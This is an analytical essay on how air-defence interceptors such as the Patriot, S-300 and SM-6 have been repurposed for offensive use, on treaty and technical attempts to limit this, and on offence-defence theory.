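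The most discussed shootdown of 2026 may not have involved a ground-launched interceptor. On 8 July Ukraine's air force announced that it had downed a Su-35 in the east. General Dan Caine later told US senators that a Ukrainian F-16 had shot down a Russian jet in early July, and *Ukrainian F-16 Shot Down Russian Fighter for the First Time* (Satam, 2026) linked the two statements. Fighter-Bomber, a Telegram channel with ties to Russian air units, appeared to confirm the loss but described several Ukrainian aircraft working with a Patriot battery.

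Other Russian channels said the Patriot had shot down the Su-35, according to Military Times' *Incredible work* (2026). The War Zone's *Ukrainian F-16 Scored First Air-To-Air Kill Against A Russian Fighter* (2026) noted that nobody had presented evidence for another theory, that F-16s had lured the jet into the battery's range. None of these accounts gives a distance, but a Ukrainian battlefield drone filmed the wreck, which suggests the jet fell fairly near the front.

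Ukraine now has fewer missiles to use in ambushes. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) reports that most of Ukraine's Soviet-era systems ran out of ammunition long ago. In 2023 the main drawback was that any equipment Ukraine moved to the border no longer protected Kyiv. Ukraine had only two Patriot batteries that November, according to the research group Oryx. Three nights after the Bryansk ambush, Russia attacked with six Kinzhals and a dozen other missiles, probably aimed mainly at Kyiv.

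### What the donors said

In May 2024 the German newspaper Bild reported that Ukraine had used a German Patriot on its own initiative at least once. Berlin and Washington responded with angry phone calls and a threat to stop supplying missiles, according to Online.ua's summary of the report, *US, Germany threatened Ukraine in case Western weapons to be used*, which does not name the incident. Bild also said that Ukraine's partners did not let it use their air-defence systems against Russian aircraft that had not yet released their weapons.

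The US government soon gave a very different account. John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, told reporters on 4 June 2024 that "there's never been a restriction on the Ukrainians shooting down hostile aircraft". He said this included Russian aircraft outside Ukrainian airspace that posed "an impending threat", and that Ukraine had shot down such aircraft since the start of the war (White House transcript, 2024). Later that month, the Pentagon also said Ukraine could hit planes in Russian airspace if they were about to fire into Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Ukraine may fire US-provided missiles into Russia*.

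Ihnat's denial in May 2023 fits Bild's version better, since a government sure of its permission would have had less reason to deny using donated systems. But Ukraine also kept quiet about its first Kinzhal interception while it waited to see how Russia would react, so ordinary military secrecy could explain the denial too. Both versions may be partly true if the donors accepted shots at aircraft about to attack but objected to a particular shot at an aircraft that was not.

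The Bryansk case shows how narrow that condition could be. In Gorbachevsky's reconstruction, the Su-34 was on its way to drop its bombs, while in 19FortyFive's account, the group was returning from a raid. Taken literally, the American wording covers a bomber only on its way to attack, and it covers an A-50 only if guiding other aircraft and missiles counts as a threat. A crew watching a radar track can't always tell whether a bomber is on its way to attack or returning.

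Germany announced on 31 May that Ukraine could use German weapons against military targets in Russia in response to the offensive near Kharkiv. Major General Christian Freuding, head of the German military's Ukraine centre, then said it was "entirely conceivable" that Patriots would fire into Russian airspace, according to European Pravda's *Germany admits Ukrainian forces may use Patriot systems to down aircraft* (2024). He called Patriots perfectly suited to fighting aircraft that drop glide bombs and said Ukraine alone was responsible for their tactical use.

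Earlier in 2024, American military planners had met Ukrainian officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, to discuss new tactics. Officials who spoke to The New York Times did not object to the Patriot ambushes and described them as an innovation Ukraine should embrace, according to UNN's *Russian Il-76 shot down by Patriot air defense system*. One question at the meeting was whether Ukraine could keep up such operations when each interceptor cost about $4 million, especially if Congress cut off aid.

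### The Il-76 and what radar cannot show

In the same New York Times report, American officials said that a Patriot had hit an Il-76 military transport. The plane crashed in Russia's Belgorod region, roughly 70 kilometres from the border, on 24 January 2024, ten days after the loss of the first A-50. Russia said that all 74 people aboard had died, including 65 Ukrainian prisoners of war on their way to an exchange. It also said its radars had detected two missiles coming from the Kharkiv region.

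Ukraine confirmed that a prisoner exchange had been due that day, but did not confirm that prisoners were on the plane or that its forces had shot it down. Its military intelligence agency said Russia had not asked for safe passage through the area, although it had done so before earlier exchanges. Russian officials said they had given Ukraine notice.

If a Patriot crew did fire, it may well have correctly identified the aircraft as a Russian transport. Radar can distinguish a large transport from a fighter by its position, speed and height, and a Russian plane would not have returned a friendly reply to Patriot's electronic query. But radar could not have shown whether the plane was carrying missiles or prisoners. Ukraine's general staff had a reason to treat such flights as targets, because it linked transports landing at Belgorod with missile attacks on Kharkiv.

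A longer range brings different kinds of aircraft within reach. Near the front, most Russian aircraft are there to fight, and an air-defence crew can recognise a bomber by its course towards its release point. Seventy kilometres behind the border, the crew also sees transports, medical flights and planes carrying prisoners. At any range, radar cannot show what an aircraft is carrying, so to identify these flights the crew depends on intelligence, or on a warning from an enemy it has little reason to trust.

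Crews can also misidentify the type of aircraft, even at much shorter distances. In July 1988, less than three months after Operation Praying Mantis, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter and fired two Standard missiles, which hit it about 15 kilometres away and killed all 290 people aboard.

On 11 November 2026, Russia lost three aircraft and their crews during a Ukrainian drone raid on St Petersburg. *Did The Russians Just Shoot Down Three Of Their Own Aircraft?* (Axe, 2026) suggests Russian forces may have shot them down by mistake. If so, it happened over Russia's own territory, where air defenders can check a radar track against flight plans or call the pilot, which a crew firing 100 kilometres into enemy airspace cannot do.

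## Rules and locks meant to hold a missile to its role

When Ukraine used donated Patriots for ambushes, its partners could complain or threaten to withhold missiles, but as far as is publicly known, they could not block a launch. Governments have sometimes tried to set firmer limits on how a missile could be used. The United States and the Soviet Union distinguished interceptors from other missiles in two treaties. The UN Security Council limited the range of Iraq's missiles, and the United States reportedly altered rocket launchers before giving them to Ukraine.

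### An exemption for interceptors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Large interceptors can also fly that far, so Article VII exempted any missile type "developed and tested solely to intercept and counter objects" not on the Earth's surface, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987).

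The word "solely" made the exemption easy to lose. If either country tested an interceptor against a ground target even once, the treaty treated every missile of that type as an ordinary weapon. Losing the exemption mattered only for a missile that had flown at least 500 kilometres, because the treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests. Most of the interceptors repurposed in recent years fall short of that. Even the RM-48U flies only about 400 kilometres, so the treaty would have allowed Russia to build it as long as Russia never tested one to 500.

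Each side could inspect the other's declared missile sites 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for another five, a total of 185 visits. Inspectors could also keep a constant watch on the gates of one missile plant in each country. Both governments promised not to hide banned missiles from satellites. The treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years, in 2001, before the serious disputes began.

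The treaty let both countries fly rockets of otherwise banned ranges for research, including as targets for missile-defence tests, if they used no more than 35 fixed launchers at declared sites. In an early dispute, Russia complained from about 1999 that some American practice targets were really banned missiles, according to Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States answered that its targets had never carried warheads, and no one has shown otherwise. But the RM-48U was also a practice target before Russia armed it, so it was reasonable to worry that a target could be used as a weapon.

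### The launchers in Romania and Poland

Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the air-defence system on American destroyers. It fires SM-3 interceptors from a version of the Mk-41 vertical launcher, which ships use for both Standard and Tomahawk missiles. The site in Romania became operational in May 2016, and the United States was preparing another in Poland. Russia called the land-based launchers a flagrant violation of the INF Treaty because they could fire Tomahawks, which have a range of well over 1,000 kilometres. In 2014 it was still unclear whether the United States would remove that ability from the land-based launchers, according to the Arms Control Association.

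Under the INF Treaty, a launcher became a banned type only after someone had loaded it with a banned ground-launched missile or tested it with one. Ships had fired Tomahawks from Mk-41 launchers for decades, but the treaty did not cover missiles launched at sea. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* calls the definitions "somewhat circular", since a missile counts as ground-launched if a ground launcher has fired it, and a launcher is banned if it has fired such a missile. On that reading, the United States could keep Mk-41s in Romania as long as nobody fired a Tomahawk from one on land.

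In December 2017 the State Department also denied that the Aegis Ashore launchers could fire Tomahawks. It said that the system lacked the necessary software, fire-control hardware and support equipment, and that agreements with Romania and Poland recorded the sites' defensive purpose.

Russia had no way to check this, because a satellite photograph of a launcher does not show what software it runs. Earlier arms-control agreements had dealt with similar problems by requiring "functionally related observable differences", visible features that make a system unable to do the forbidden task. The Congressional Research Service points out that the INF Treaty had no such requirement. Such a requirement would also have been hard to meet by resizing the launch cells. An SM-3 interceptor is about 6.6 metres long and a Tomahawk cruise missile with its booster is about 6.3, so a cell too short for the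 Tomahawk would also be too short for the SM-3.

The United States had its own complaint, about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown it more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed countries to test naval missiles from a fixed launcher on land, so neither series of tests looked like a violation until American analysts concluded that both involved the same missile. The United States had noticed tests in 2008 but did not accuse Russia publicly until July 2014. Russia denied the charge. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, and the treaty ended.

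Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on San Nicolas Island, California, hitting a target more than 500 kilometres away. The launcher appeared to be bolted to a semi-trailer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*. President Vladimir Putin said the violation was now "evident, and impossible to dispute", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* reported. The Pentagon replied that the tested system differed from the one in Romania, and that the Romanian one could not fire a Tomahawk, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Tests First Ground-Launched Cruise Missile Since INF Withdrawal*.

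Putin was wrong about the law, since nobody had fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk-41 while the treaty was in force. The test showed that a Mk-41 on land can fire a Tomahawk once it has the right electronics, and that American engineers could put such a system together in months, but it showed nothing about the equipment in Romania. Had the treaty still applied, the launch would have outlawed every launcher of the same type, and the two governments would have argued over whether that included the ones in Romania.

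In January 2022, with Russian troops massed around Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss ways to confirm that neither Aegis Ashore site held Tomahawks. In return it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022). The Polish institute PISM, in *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands*, expected this to mean inspections, with the consent of Poland and Romania. Moscow replied in writing that the idea could be studied further, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Russia invaded Ukraine in February.

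Inspectors could have confirmed that the cells held no Tomahawks on the day they looked, but they would have had to keep returning to rule out a later delivery of missiles and software. Even then, no inspection might have satisfied Putin, because the Federation of American Scientists suggested that his main objection was to having American missile defences in Europe at all.

The end of the treaty freed the US Army to field Typhon. In May 2026 American and Philippine soldiers fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon launcher at a target about 600 kilometres away (Chavez, 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*). The Biden administration had planned to station Typhon in Germany temporarily, but by May 2026 its successor had effectively shelved the plan, according to Höller (2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned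 US drawdown*). Two months later Germany decided to buy Tomahawks and base them on its own soil (Defense News, 2026, *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*).

Engineers had also been designing other missiles to stay under the limit. The US Army originally planned its Precision Strike Missile for a range of less than 500 kilometres. According to *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran* (Liang, 2026), the Army tested it beyond that range in October 2021, and American forces used it against Iran in 2026. The missile uses the same launchers as the older ATACMS, which flies only 300 kilometres. Russia's foreign ministry pointed out that those launchers would also have become illegal under the old rules.

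### Why the ABM Treaty banned tests

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with conversion in the other direction. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles, on the theory that a strong defence on one side would push the other to build more missiles. Each country could defend two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. But both also had air-defence missiles to use against bombers. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* describes the concern that if engineers could upgrade these to stop ballistic missiles, a country might acquire a nationwide defence from batteries it already had.

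In Article VI, both countries therefore promised not to give missiles, launchers and radars built for other purposes the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The Department of State (1972) gave the modification of air-defence missiles as an example of what the first promise ruled out. Each side would monitor the other with satellites and other remote sensors, without inspectors visiting, and a Standing Consultative Commission would discuss anything suspicious.

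A promise about capability is hard to check with such methods. If the Lapwing's owner had signed the treaty, a foreign analyst judging whether a Lapwing could hit an incoming warhead would need to know how sharply it turns, how sensitive its seeker is, how fast its fuze reacts and how early its radar can pass on a target. The owner keeps these figures secret, and two analysts who had them might still disagree.

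A test is an event with a time, a place and a flight path. Foreign radars, ships and satellites can record it, and the record doesn't depend on what the owner says the missile is for. In April 1972 the American delegation listed events that it would count as testing in an ABM mode, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). For an air-defence missile, they included:

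- a flight against a target that follows the path of a strategic ballistic missile;
- a flight together with the test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range;
- a flight to an altitude that makes no sense against aircraft.

Warheads and aircraft differ greatly in speed and altitude. A warhead on a 10,000-kilometre flight arrives at about 7 kilometres per second, roughly ten times the speed of a fast fighter. Few aircraft fly above 20 kilometres, so a test in which an interceptor climbs to 100 kilometres is not a test against bombers. The list also covered launchers that fire an ABM interceptor and radars that measure a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere.

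Banning tests also limits capability indirectly, since a general is unlikely to trust a country's survival to a converted missile that has never been tested against the right kind of target. This limit is only partial, because engineers can learn a good deal from simulations or from tests against slower missiles, and then estimate how the interceptor would perform against a faster one.

In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed what looked like a radar of the S-200 air-defence system tracking Soviet strategic missiles during test flights. American officials raised the matter in the commission in early 1975, and the activity soon stopped. The S-200's designers may have learned something from the data before then, but the rule worked roughly as intended. The United States could point to specific events, and the Soviet Union could end the dispute without revealing what the radar could do.

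The treaty also allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might help direct a nationwide missile defence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and said it was for tracking objects in space. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1984 that the dispute came down to how one interpreted Soviet intent, though the radar's location was known. In August 1988 a senior Soviet arms-control official, Viktor Karpov, privately accepted that the radar was in the wrong place, according to an American account in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

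The rule about tests became harder to apply when both countries wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. The treaty did not precisely separate these defences from defences against strategic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The United States wanted to build advanced systems that might, in theory, have some ability to stop strategic missiles too. In 1997 negotiators proposed another limit on tests, under which defences against shorter-range missiles would be legal if nobody tested them against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The two limits are roughly equivalent, since a warhead needs a speed of about 5 kilometres per second to travel that far.

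Those agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In November 2020 the destroyer USS John Finn used an SM-3 to shoot down a target representing an intercontinental missile. The treaty would have forbidden that test, and it banned all sea-based defences against such missiles.

### Iraq's Al Samoud 2

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq could keep shorter-range missiles and its air defences, including the S-75. It therefore had a legal stock of S-75 rocket engines that could also be used in ballistic missiles.

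In January 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the previous inspection commission had ordered Iraq in 1994 to keep its missiles under 600 millimetres in diameter. In 1997 the commission had also prohibited Iraq from using engines from certain surface-to-air missiles in ballistic missiles. The diameter rule roughly limited a missile's fuel, and therefore its range, and inspectors could check it with a tape measure.

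Iraq broke both rules with the Al Samoud 2. It widened the missile from 500 to 760 millimetres, making its cross-section about 2.3 times as large. It also imported around 380 S-75 engines outside the UN's import controls and removed others from about 180 of its own interceptors, according to the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC, 2003). Inspectors were absent from Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002.

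Iraq's own test data showed that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded the 150-kilometre limit in 13 of 40 flights, by no more than 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to the Global Policy Forum. The longest flight was 183 kilometres, which the Washington Institute put at 22 per cent over the limit. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* reported that experts from seven countries with missile programmes, including Russia, China and France, met in New York on 11 and 12 February 2003. They concluded unanimously that the missile could exceed the limit.

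Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called the destruction of the missiles "unacceptable" and said they were "practically within the range we are allowed to have", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Big test for pride of Iraqi arsenal* (2003). The breach was indeed small, since by the distance formula used for the S-300, a missile needs only about 10 per cent more speed to fly 183 kilometres than to fly 150. The Washington Institute noted that even a legal missile could have reached targets throughout Kuwait and parts of Jordan and Turkey, although Iraq would have had to move its launchers into the no-fly zones to hit Kuwait or Turkey.

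An exact limit is useful partly because it leaves little room for argument. The Security Council did not have to decide whether the extra 33 kilometres mattered militarily or what Iraq meant to do with them.

On 21 February Blix ordered Iraq to destroy all its Al Samoud 2 missiles, their warheads and the 380 imported engines. A UN spokesman listed the items in a briefing on the website of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Iraq had to start by 1 March, and inspectors would choose among explosives, crushing and melting, according to the letter reposted by Galen (2003). The experts thought a new engine test stand could test engines more powerful than the S-75's, but the inspectors decided only to monitor it.

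Iraq complied despite Aziz's objection. A later tally on the IAEA website listed 55 missiles, 28 warheads and two launchers as destroyed, along with software for launching the missile. The work was unfinished on 17 March, and the American-led invasion began three days later, so it is impossible to know whether the limit would have lasted. Inspectors would probably have had to stay in Iraq for years to enforce it, because the country still had engineers who knew how to build a ballistic missile around an interceptor's engine.

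### The altered HIMARS launchers

HIMARS is an American truck that fires rockets at ground targets. It is not an air defence system, but the launchers sent to Ukraine are a rare public example of a supplier building a limit into a weapon.

On 5 December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, in particular ATACMS. By then it had supplied 20 launchers, with satellite-guided rockets that fly about 80 kilometres, according to LB.ua's *US modifies HIMARS provided to Ukraine* (2022). The Pentagon counted 38 launchers, including those it had promised, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*. Fired from 30 kilometres behind the front, the rockets reach 50 kilometres beyond it, while ATACMS would reach 270.

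Washington was already refusing to supply ATACMS because it feared that Ukraine would use them to strike inside Russia and that Russia might respond by widening the war. The lock was meant to stop Ukraine from firing any ATACMS it got from another country. American officials said the changes involved both hardware and software, according to TASS, but nobody has published the details. This kind of launcher has to identify the missile it carries and send it target data, so an engineer could block one type of missile without affecting the rest.

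A lock of this sort makes compliance largely automatic, so the United States did not have to inspect Ukrainian launchers or trust each crew's judgement. Ukrainian engineers had the launchers and might have found a way around the lock, but they depended on the United States for rockets and spare parts. There is no public evidence that they tried to bypass it.

The lock was much weaker as reassurance for Russia. The United States kept it secret for months, so it could not have reassured anyone in Moscow who did not know of it. After the newspaper described it, Russia had only the word of unnamed American officials. The analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that the United States could reverse the change whenever it chose.

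The United States later supplied ATACMS to Ukraine, which first fired them in October 2023, and in November 2024 it allowed Ukraine to strike inside Russia with them. Any HIMARS that fired one must have arrived without the lock or lost it before firing. As far as the public record shows, the Ukrainians did not bypass the lock while the United States still wanted it in place.

### Tests, launchers, components and design

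The four attempts controlled different things, some easier to control than others. The table ranks the attempts by how well they worked.

| Rank | What the rule controlled | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests | ABM Treaty, Article VI | Largely held for 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
| 2 | Launcher | HIMARS | Apparently held until the supplier changed its policy |
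| 3 | Components | S-75 engines in Iraq | Iraq broke the ban while inspectors were away |
| 4 | Design | Interceptor exemption and Aegis Ashore | No known abuse of the exemption, but no way to settle the launcher dispute |

Rules about tests rank first because an opponent can enforce them from a distance. Iraq's case also supports this ranking, since flight tests provided the clearest evidence against the Al Samoud 2. Such rules work less well if a country can disguise one kind of test as another, as Russia apparently did with the 9M729. They also do not help against a capability that a country tested before it signed. The S-300's ground-attack mode was part of the original Soviet design, so a ban on new tests in 2011 might have reduced Russian crews' practice but would not have removed the mode.

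The order of the next two, the HIMARS lock and the ban on S-75 engines, is less certain. The HIMARS lock restrained an ally that needed the supplier's goodwill, and it might have failed quickly against a hostile owner with time and good engineers. The engine ban had to restrain a government that wanted to evade it. A ban on components also has to allow legitimate uses, so as long as Iraq could keep S-75s for air defence, it had a supply of engines it could remove.

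Design comes last because it depends partly on what the makers intended. The INF Treaty based its exemption on test records as well as design, and the test records could be checked. For the launchers in Romania, the United States relied on a design difference that only it could see.

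## Why some interceptors were repurposed and others were not

Whether owners repurposed their interceptors depended more on the missile itself and on the other weapons they had than on any treaty or technical lock. Neither prevented Russia from firing S-300s at cities or the US Navy from firing an SM-6 at a ship. The table compares the main cases.

| Interceptor and new use | What changed | Who decided | Time needed | Result | Cost to the defence |
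|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM-6 against ships | Mostly software, plus target reports from other ships or aircraft | US Navy and Pentagon leaders | Just over two years from first deployment to the test | Sank an undefended frigate; no confirmed hit in combat | One interceptor fewer per shot, at about $4 million |
| S-300 and S-400 missiles against cities | Target data, and perhaps satellite receivers | Russian commanders | None, because the mode was part of the original design | Killed dozens of civilians; probably inaccurate at long range | Little for old 5V55s, more for modern 48N6s |
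| RM-48U | Guidance, warhead and other parts | Russia's military and arms industry | Unknown; output passed 200 in 2025 | Ukraine stopped 5 of 98 missiles in four attacks, Iskanders included | Up to 17 launchers and some factory capacity |
| S-200 against ground targets | Probably guidance | Apparently Ukraine's military | Unknown | One missile hit a sawmill | Almost nothing at the time |
| Patriot ambushes | Position and tactics | Ukraine's air force, reportedly with objections from donors | About a month after training | Five aircraft in five minutes, by Ukraine's count | Less protection for Kyiv |

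Ukrainian crews could start quickly because they did not modify the missile, whereas Russia needed a production line for the RM-48U. Software changes can also fail, even though they seem simpler than new hardware. CSIS reports that an error in the SM-6's fuze software caused two test failures in 2010 and led to a redesign. This was years before the Navy tried the missile against a ship.

### What the cases have in common

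Every owner in the table already had launchers for the missile, and most had trained crews. Having these in place probably saved more than any other factor, because a navy that buys a new anti-ship missile may also have to fit new launchers to its ships, train sailors and stock spare parts.

The owners also lacked a better weapon for the particular job, even if they had plenty of others. The US Navy's Harpoon had a shorter range than newer Russian and Chinese missiles. Ukraine had no fighter that could safely attack aircraft over Bryansk. Russia apparently had too few precision missiles to use on every warehouse and railway bridge. The RM-48U fits this pattern least, because Russia was also making plenty of Iskanders by 2026 and seems to have just wanted more missiles.

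Spare stock affected how many interceptors a country repurposed more than whether it repurposed any. Russia fired salvos of old 5V55s at Mykolaiv for weeks. The SM-6 was never surplus, since by May 2015 Raytheon had delivered only 180 of the 1,800 that CSIS says the Navy planned to buy. Ukraine's Patriots were even scarcer. The United States and Ukraine still used these missiles in new ways, but sparingly.

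Range mattered for the SM-6, the Patriot and the 48N6DMs that reached Kyiv. Interceptors have powerful motors and light warheads, and a 48N6 weighs at least ten times as much as its warhead. This makes them an expensive way to deliver explosives, but it also lets them reach distant targets on the ground.

In all of these cases, someone repurposed an interceptor, so they can't show how often the same conditions existed and no one did. A surplus would explain little if most armies with old interceptors scrapped them. Interceptors with no known strike use are a better test of whether these conditions matter.

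### Interceptors that kept their original targets

There is no public record of anyone firing a Tamir, a THAAD interceptor or an SM-3 at a target on land or at sea.

The Tamir is the interceptor in Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets. It weighs about 90 kilograms, including a warhead of about 11 kilograms. Engineers could probably adapt it to hit a fixed point on the ground, where its fragments would be dangerous to people nearby. But a 155-millimetre howitzer shell contains 7 to 11 kilograms of explosive and costs a few thousand dollars, while a Tamir costs roughly $50,000. Israel also has guided rockets and an air force that can reach anything within the Tamir's range. The Tamir's design makes it a poor strike weapon, but the lack of need is enough to explain why nobody has used it as one.

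THAAD, or Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, is a US Army system that stops ballistic missiles at altitudes of roughly 40 to 150 kilometres. Its interceptor has enough range for a ground attack but would deliver very little to the target. It reaches about 2.8 kilometres per second, and by the distance formula used for the S-300, an object launched at that speed could land about 800 kilometres away. However, the kill vehicle, the part that hits the target, carries no explosive, and its infrared seeker is built to find a warm object high in the sky.

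A hit-to-kill interceptor also loses most of its impact energy against a stationary target, because much of the closing speed in an interception comes from the incoming warhead. If an interceptor and a warhead meet at 5 kilometres per second, each kilogram of the interceptor strikes with 12.5 million joules, equivalent to about 3 kilograms of TNT. If the interceptor hits a building at 1 kilometre per second, each kilogram strikes with 0.5 million joules, equivalent to 0.12 kilograms of TNT.

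The SM-3 is even more specialised, because its kill vehicle works only above the atmosphere, where it steers with small thrusters. It has no fins or heat shield, so it could not descend through the atmosphere to hit a ship. Engineers would have to replace it with a warhead that could survive re-entry and find a target, which would amount to building a new ballistic missile on an existing motor. The US Navy has little reason to do so, because Tomahawks and SM-6s fit the same launch cells and an SM-3 costs more than $10 million.

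Patriot's PAC-2 interceptor was probably capable of some kind of ground attack, but Ukraine had good reasons to save it for aircraft and missiles. Its 90-kilogram fragmentation warhead, long range and radio steering make it similar to the S-300. Ukraine badly needed long-range weapons and appears to have fired S-200s at ground targets, but there is no public evidence that it fired a Patriot at one. Patriots were scarce, and the donors could stop supplying them. Ukraine could also use HIMARS guided rockets, which carried a warhead of about the same weight for less than a tenth of the price, though over a shorter distance.

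The record of the Tamir, THAAD and SM-3 is also less reassuring because their main owners, including Israel, the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, can afford dedicated strike weapons. The Soviet Union exported the S-75 much more widely, and some of the missiles ended up with armed forces that had few alternatives. It is unknown whether the Houthis would have repurposed THAAD motors if they had acquired a few hundred.

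### The satellite shot of 2008

The US Navy did once use the SM-3 against a new kind of target, an American spy satellite. USA-193 had failed soon after its launch in December 2006, and by early 2008 it was falling towards Earth with about 450 kilograms of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, still on board. President George W. Bush ordered the Navy to shoot it down. On 20 February the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired one SM-3 from the Pacific and hit the satellite at an altitude of about 247 kilometres.

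Engineers had spent about six weeks modifying three missiles and the ship's software. The satellite was faster than the ballistic missiles the SM-3 was designed to stop, and it looked different in infrared. It was otherwise an easy target because it followed a predictable orbit and carried no decoys, and the Navy could choose when to fire. The kill vehicle and the satellite collided at about 9.8 kilometres per second, which gave each kilogram of the kill vehicle 48 million joules of kinetic energy, nearly 100 times as much as in the building example.

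The SM-3's seeker could already find objects in space, so it could find a satellite once engineers had changed the software. No software change would have let the kill vehicle hit a ship. The SM-6 was easy to adapt for use against ships because a ship stands out from the sea on radar. The Patriot was also easy to adapt because its crews were still shooting at aircraft. Russian crews used command guidance instead of the S-300's radar homing, but they lost accuracy.

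US officials said they wanted to protect people from the hydrazine, and the Missile Defense Agency called the shot a one-time mission. Russia's defence ministry suspected it was a weapons test. Both accounts could be right, because even a shot fired for safety would show that an American warship could destroy a satellite in low orbit.

### Jervis's test for a defensive weapon

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when a country can protect itself without threatening its neighbours. He argued that if defensive weapons are useless for attack, countries satisfied with their borders can recognise each other by what they buy. They also get some warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to acquire offensive weapons first. And if every country is satisfied, they can agree to ban the weapons that are useful for attack.

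Jervis considered a weapon purely defensive if it could keep an enemy out but could not enter the enemy's land. Fortifications were his clearest example. Anti-aircraft missiles were harder to classify because they seem useful only against an approaching attacker, but can also advance with an army and protect it from air attack. He still considered short-range ones more useful for defence because they could not reach far into enemy territory.

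That argument depends on range, and it doesn't hold for the SM-6, which can fly 370 kilometres, or for a Patriot crew that attacks aircraft across a border. Jervis also thought that weapons and strategies that rely on surprise are almost always offensive. By that standard the Bryansk ambush was offensive, because it would have failed if the Russian pilots had known about the hidden battery. But Jervis accepted that a country defending itself may need offensive weapons, for example to retake lost territory, and Ukraine was in that position.

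Jervis argued that, among nuclear powers, weapons that block retaliation should be considered offensive and weapons that retaliate defensive. If each side is safe because the other fears retaliation, a country that can block retaliation may feel free to attack. This helps explain why interceptors that can't hit anything on the ground can still alarm a rival. Russia objected to the SM-3 site in Romania, and China objected to THAAD in South Korea, chiefly because its radar could reach into China.

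### An army that could only defend

In the 1970s and 1980s, a group of mostly European researchers tried to design armed forces that would pass a test like Jervis's, an idea they called non-offensive defence. Horst Afheldt, a West German peace researcher, proposed covering the country with small infantry units, each defending its own area with anti-tank weapons. This army could wear down an invader, but without tank divisions or bombers it could hardly attack another country. It would also offer few large targets, so an enemy would gain little by striking first.

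For air defence, the same approach would mean using fixed or short-range interceptors that could not reach across the border. These work well against attackers that have to fly over their targets. Against bombers with glide bombs, they protect only towns farther from the border than the bombs can glide. Closer to the border, crews would have to shoot down the bombs themselves, which are smaller, cheaper and more numerous than the aircraft.

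Critics of non-offensive defence also argued that an army built on this principle could not retake lost ground, and that an aggressor would risk less if its own territory was safe. Ukraine's experience supports both objections. Some researchers assumed that a force becomes more offensive as its share of offensive weapons grows. The S-300 makes that share hard to calculate because the same missile can be used for defence or attack.

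### The sceptics

Jack Levy, another American political scientist, argued in 1984 that scholars used the idea of a balance between offence and defence in incompatible ways. Some meant how easily an army could conquer territory, while others meant the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needed or the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use in theory. The imaginary Lapwing interceptor illustrates his point because it is defensive in some senses and not in others.

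Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, studied railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He accepted that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but concluded that beliefs about this balance had little effect on the likelihood of war. In a later book he found that mobility, usually thought to favour attackers, could also serve defensive goals. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *War and the Engineers*, a review of that book, criticised him for separating equipment from military organisation and doctrine.

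The missile cases support this criticism. A missile on its own is often impossible to classify, but a whole unit can be much easier. The SM-6 is ambiguous on a destroyer but easy to recognise as a strike weapon in a Typhon battery. Russia's RM-48U units were distinct enough for Ukrainian intelligence to estimate how many launchers they had. The cases provide less evidence about Lieber's main conclusion, because Russia and Ukraine repurposed their missiles after the war had started.

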